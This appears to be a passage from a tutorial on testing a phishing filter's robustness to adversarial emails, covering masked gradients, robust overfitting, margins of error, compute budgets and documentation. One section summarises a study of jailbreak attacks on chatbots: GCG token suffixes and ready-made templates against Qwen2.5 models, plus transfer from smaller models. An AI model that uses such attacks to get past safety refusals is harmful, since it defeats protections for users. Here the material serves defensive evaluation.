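Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the loss. A model's gradients are masked if they give the attack little useful guidance even though damaging changes exist. The attack then fails, and the model looks robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) write in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that many published defences turned out to rely on masked gradients, and that stronger attacks broke them.

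B has this problem because it is made of decision trees. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack would probably fail completely on B, and a careless team might conclude that B was the most robust candidate. The company should instead attack B with a search that tests how word changes affect the score, or one that uses the trees' structure to find which words matter.

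For C and D, several results would be warning signs:

- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- Emails that fool a similar model also fool this one, although direct attacks on it failed.
- Many more queries, or permission to change every word, hardly raise the success rate.

No single check is enough. *Auto-ART* reports that there is still no unified procedure for all types of system, and cites work that attributes overestimates of robustness in networks trained with TRADES to masking.

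### The first results

The company runs the attacks on 1,000 phishing emails that each model had classified correctly. The attacks succeed 41% of the time against B, 38% against C and 22% against D, so none of the three meets the requirement.

For an observed rate *q* on *n* emails, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

The margin of error is 3 points for B and C, so the 3-point difference between them may be due to chance. For D it is 2.6 points, so D's true rate could be as low as 19.4%. The company still shouldn't pass D, because the true rate could also be as high as 24.6%. A cautious rule is to pass a model only if its whole interval is below 20%. With 1,000 emails, that requires an observed rate of at most about 17.6%.

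D is close enough that adversarial training will probably be sufficient, and training takes fewer resources than switching to E. The company trains B, C and D on attacked emails. B improves but stays well above 20%, so only C and D are left.

### When to stop adversarial training

Adversarial training that goes on for too long can make a network worse at classifying attacked images it hasn't seen, a problem Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting. They trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes through the data. Shortly after the hundredth pass, it got 43.2% of attacked test images wrong. By the end it got 51.4% wrong, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling. Its error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a team checking only that error would have kept the less robust version.

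A rise in clean error is sometimes a sign that the error under attack is rising too. On ImageNet, clean error rose from 37.0% to 50.5% while the error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. But a team can't count on that sign, so it should use attacked validation data to choose the stopping point. When Rice and colleagues did this with 1,000 validation images and a smaller network, the version they picked had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, compared with 46.7% for the best version in hindsight. None of the other remedies they tried, such as weight decay, worked better on its own.

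Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every network width they tried, but the lowest error under attack still fell as the networks got wider. Robust overfitting is therefore not a reason to choose a smaller model. Longer training and greater width both make a model more complex in some sense, but here they had opposite effects on error under attack.

Later work suggests that a shortage of data is a large part of the cause. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.4% at its best to 45.3% at the end of training on the original CIFAR-10 images. Adding 100,000 artificial images reduced the drop from 9.1 to 5.4 points, and adding 500,000 eliminated it. With 20 million artificial images, longer training kept improving robust accuracy.

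Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation. Cars and trucks both have wheels, which help a network tell either from a bird. But wheels on a car also raise the score for "truck", so late in training the network reduces its loss by relying less on them. The explanation fits their measurements on image networks but is less convincing for a filter with only two classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead attributes the problem to the usual training objective, and reports that a different objective eliminated it in its experiments.

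With very little data, adversarial training may make a model less robust. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes an experiment with only 20 Waterbirds images and an attack that changed the lighting. Even with early stopping, the average error under attack was 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with ordinary training. The phishing company has far more data, but it should still keep the ordinarily trained version for comparison.

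The company saves C at several points and attacks a separate set of validation emails each time. It has to generate new attacks against each version, because emails that fooled an earlier version may not fool a later one.

| Rounds of adversarial training | Clean error | Attack success, training emails | Attack success, validation emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9% | 21% | 24% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 11% | 14% |
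| 20 | 2.7% | 5% | 18% |
| 40 | 2.7% | 1% | 23% |

Clean error is lower at 20 or 40 rounds, but the company stops at 10. The 14% attack success rate is the best of four results and may be partly luck, so the company then attacks 1,000 fresh phishing emails. The attacks succeed on 15% of them. D, trained and tested in the same way, has a clean error of 2.5% and an attack success rate of 9%.

### How much computation an attack needs

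These rates apply to a budget of 1,000 queries. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computation, even against adversarially trained models, so a rate measured at one budget doesn't show how much effort the attacks took. If two filters each let 15% of attacked emails through within 1,000 attempts, but one reaches 10% after 20 attempts and the other after 600, the second is much safer because the company has a good chance of noticing and blocking someone who sends 600 versions of an email.

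Ehghaghi and colleagues measure this with risk-compute curves. They attacked chatbots with harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request. For each number of steps, they plotted the share of requests that had succeeded so far against the average computation spent per request. They summarise each curve by the computation needed to reach 50% success and by average efficiency, which is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. Average efficiency is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. Against one model, neither of two attacks reached 50%, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

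The table compares three sizes of Qwen2.5 under GCG, the gradient-based attack that adds tokens to a text, and a low-compute attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | GCG: computation for 50% | Templates: computation for 50% | GCG: success after ten steps | Templates: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
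| 0.5 billion | 20 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

Attacking the largest model took 20 times as much computation as attacking the smallest with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with the template attack. Part of this contrast comes from how computation was counted. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a bigger model. The totals also include the computation used by a separate model to judge every reply, which doesn't depend on the target's size. The success rates after ten steps are clearer evidence that size helped against GCG but hardly at all against templates.

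Attackers can also avoid the extra computation by optimising their text on a smaller model. Text that the researchers optimised on the smallest model fooled a different model with 8 billion parameters on 15% of requests. Training mattered as well as size. The researchers tested templates on four versions of another 8-billion-parameter model, saved at successive stages of training. The templates took between 9 and 52 trillion operations to succeed half the time, depending on the version, and the most resistant version was not the final one.

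The study didn't include adapted attacks or models above 8 billion parameters, and it used an automated judge to decide which attacks had succeeded. Its results are still a good reason to plot the whole curve, including low-effort attacks. For the phishing filter, the horizontal axis should be the number of emails sent.

### When robustness is not worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models. They compare the accuracy that a robust model gives up with the attacks it prevents. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost. If all errors cost the same, every attack fools the ordinary model and none gains anything against the robust one, then robustness pays when

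*z* < *A* × *p*

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

Adversarial training raised C's clean error by 0.4 points, from 2.4% to 2.8%, but cut its error on attacked phishing emails by 22.1 points, from 39.5% to 17.4%. At those rates, it reduces total error if attacks make up more than about 1.8% of all emails. The formula above gives a lower threshold, 0.41%, because its assumption about success rates is too favourable to the robust model. If letting an attack through is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, the 1.8% threshold falls to about 0.18%.

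The company can estimate what share of incoming emails are attacks by having people check a random sample, a kind of audit that Raff and colleagues recommend. If a sample of 1,000 emails contains no attacks, the true share is probably below 0.3%. Adversarial training would then not be worthwhile if all errors did equal harm, but it might be if successful attacks do much more harm than other errors.

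Robust training can also take far more computation than ordinary training, easily 100 to 1,000 times as much according to Raff and colleagues. It can take far less if the model is already pre-trained. In one of Howe and colleagues' spam experiments, adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10% using 0.001% of the computation of pre-training.

Other protections may be even cheaper. The company could add rules outside the model, limit how many emails a new sender can submit, or retrain the model often enough that old attacks stop working. In the Proofpoint case, the attackers fooled one model, but other parts of the detection system kept working.

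Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to rate how realistic each attack is. They do recommend robustness for governments, banks and other valuable targets, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as other security improves.

Many models do not even need to be tested under attack. If a company forecasts its electricity use from its own meters, no outsider supplies the inputs or gains much from a wrong forecast. A phishing filter should be tested because its inputs come from people who want to get past it. The test is worthwhile even if the company then decides against adversarial training, since otherwise it would have to guess how much the training could help.

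### Choosing between C and D

| Model | Clean error | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy on phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.7% | 41% | 57.4% |
| C | 2.4% | 38% | 60.5% |
| D | 2.2% | 22% | 76.3% |
| C after adversarial training | 2.8% | 15% | 82.6% |
| D after adversarial training | 2.5% | 9% | 88.7% |

The trained C has a robust accuracy of 0.972 × 0.85, or 82.6%, assuming it is equally accurate on phishing and legitimate emails. If all its errors were missed phishing emails, it would miss 5.6% of them even without an attack, and its robust accuracy would be 80.2%. Both figures are above the 75% that the company accepted when it set the requirement.

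The margin of error for C's 15% is about 2.2 points, so the true rate is probably between 12.8% and 17.2%. Emails from the same campaign tend to fail together, which makes the real margin wider. If each campaign had ten emails and the correlation between outcomes within a campaign were 0.1, the margin would be about 3 points, and the whole interval would still be below 20%.

C is therefore the simplest candidate that meets the requirement, and the company should choose it. D is more robust, and the 6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the limits the company set in advance take priority over a better score and the one-standard-error rule.

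C's clean error is only 0.2 points below the ceiling, so before installing C, the company should test it on emails that arrive after all the training data. If C gets 3.3% of those wrong and D 2.7%, D becomes the simplest model that passes. The company should also retrain C with other random seeds. If one copy failed with an attack success rate of 22%, the company could still install the copy that passed, but it would have to repeat the attack tests after every retraining.

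A higher estimate of the damage from phishing could also justify D. Of every 1,000 attacked phishing emails, C lets about 174 through and D about 113. If the company receives 1,000 a month and each one that gets through costs $50 on average, D saves about $3,050 a month. That would justify D if it costs $2,000 a month more to run, but not if it costs $5,000 more. If the company chooses D for this reason, it would have to tighten its written requirement and explain why. It should also check whether D can meet the new limit. If the limit were 10%, D's result of 9% would not be enough, because the margin of error is 1.8 points and the true rate could be above 10%.

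D might also do much better against changes the requirement leaves out, such as an added paragraph of harmless text or emails from a new office. The company should test for these changes and report the results separately.

### The written justification

The National Cyber Security Centre recommends reviewing a model's security before it goes into use, giving every model an owner, and recording its training data, intended scope and limitations. To justify the model's complexity, the company also has to record why the simpler candidates failed and why it didn't need a larger model.

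| Item | Entry for C |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Error of at most 3%; attack success rate of at most 20% with up to five changed words; date when the company set these limits |
| Simpler candidates | A had an error of 4.9%. B's attack success rate was 41%, and still above 20% after adversarial training |
| Larger candidates | D was more robust than the task required. E was not tested, since D had already passed |
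| Results | Clean error and attack success rate with margins of error, and the range over retrained copies |
| Attacks | Software and versions, the attacker's knowledge, 1,000 queries per email, adapted attacks, checks for masked gradients |
| Training | Data version, ten rounds of adversarial training, stopping point chosen on attacked validation emails |
| Known weaknesses | Results for inserted text, new offices and emails without the footer |
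| Review | Owner, fingerprint of the model file, and events that require new tests |

This record should be detailed enough for another team to repeat the tests. The company should keep the details internal, because the Centre warns that information about a model's architecture, performance and training data can help attackers. The company needs to test again when attackers change their methods or when it changes the requirement. It also needs to test again after every retraining, because the Centre advises treating a retrained model as a new one.
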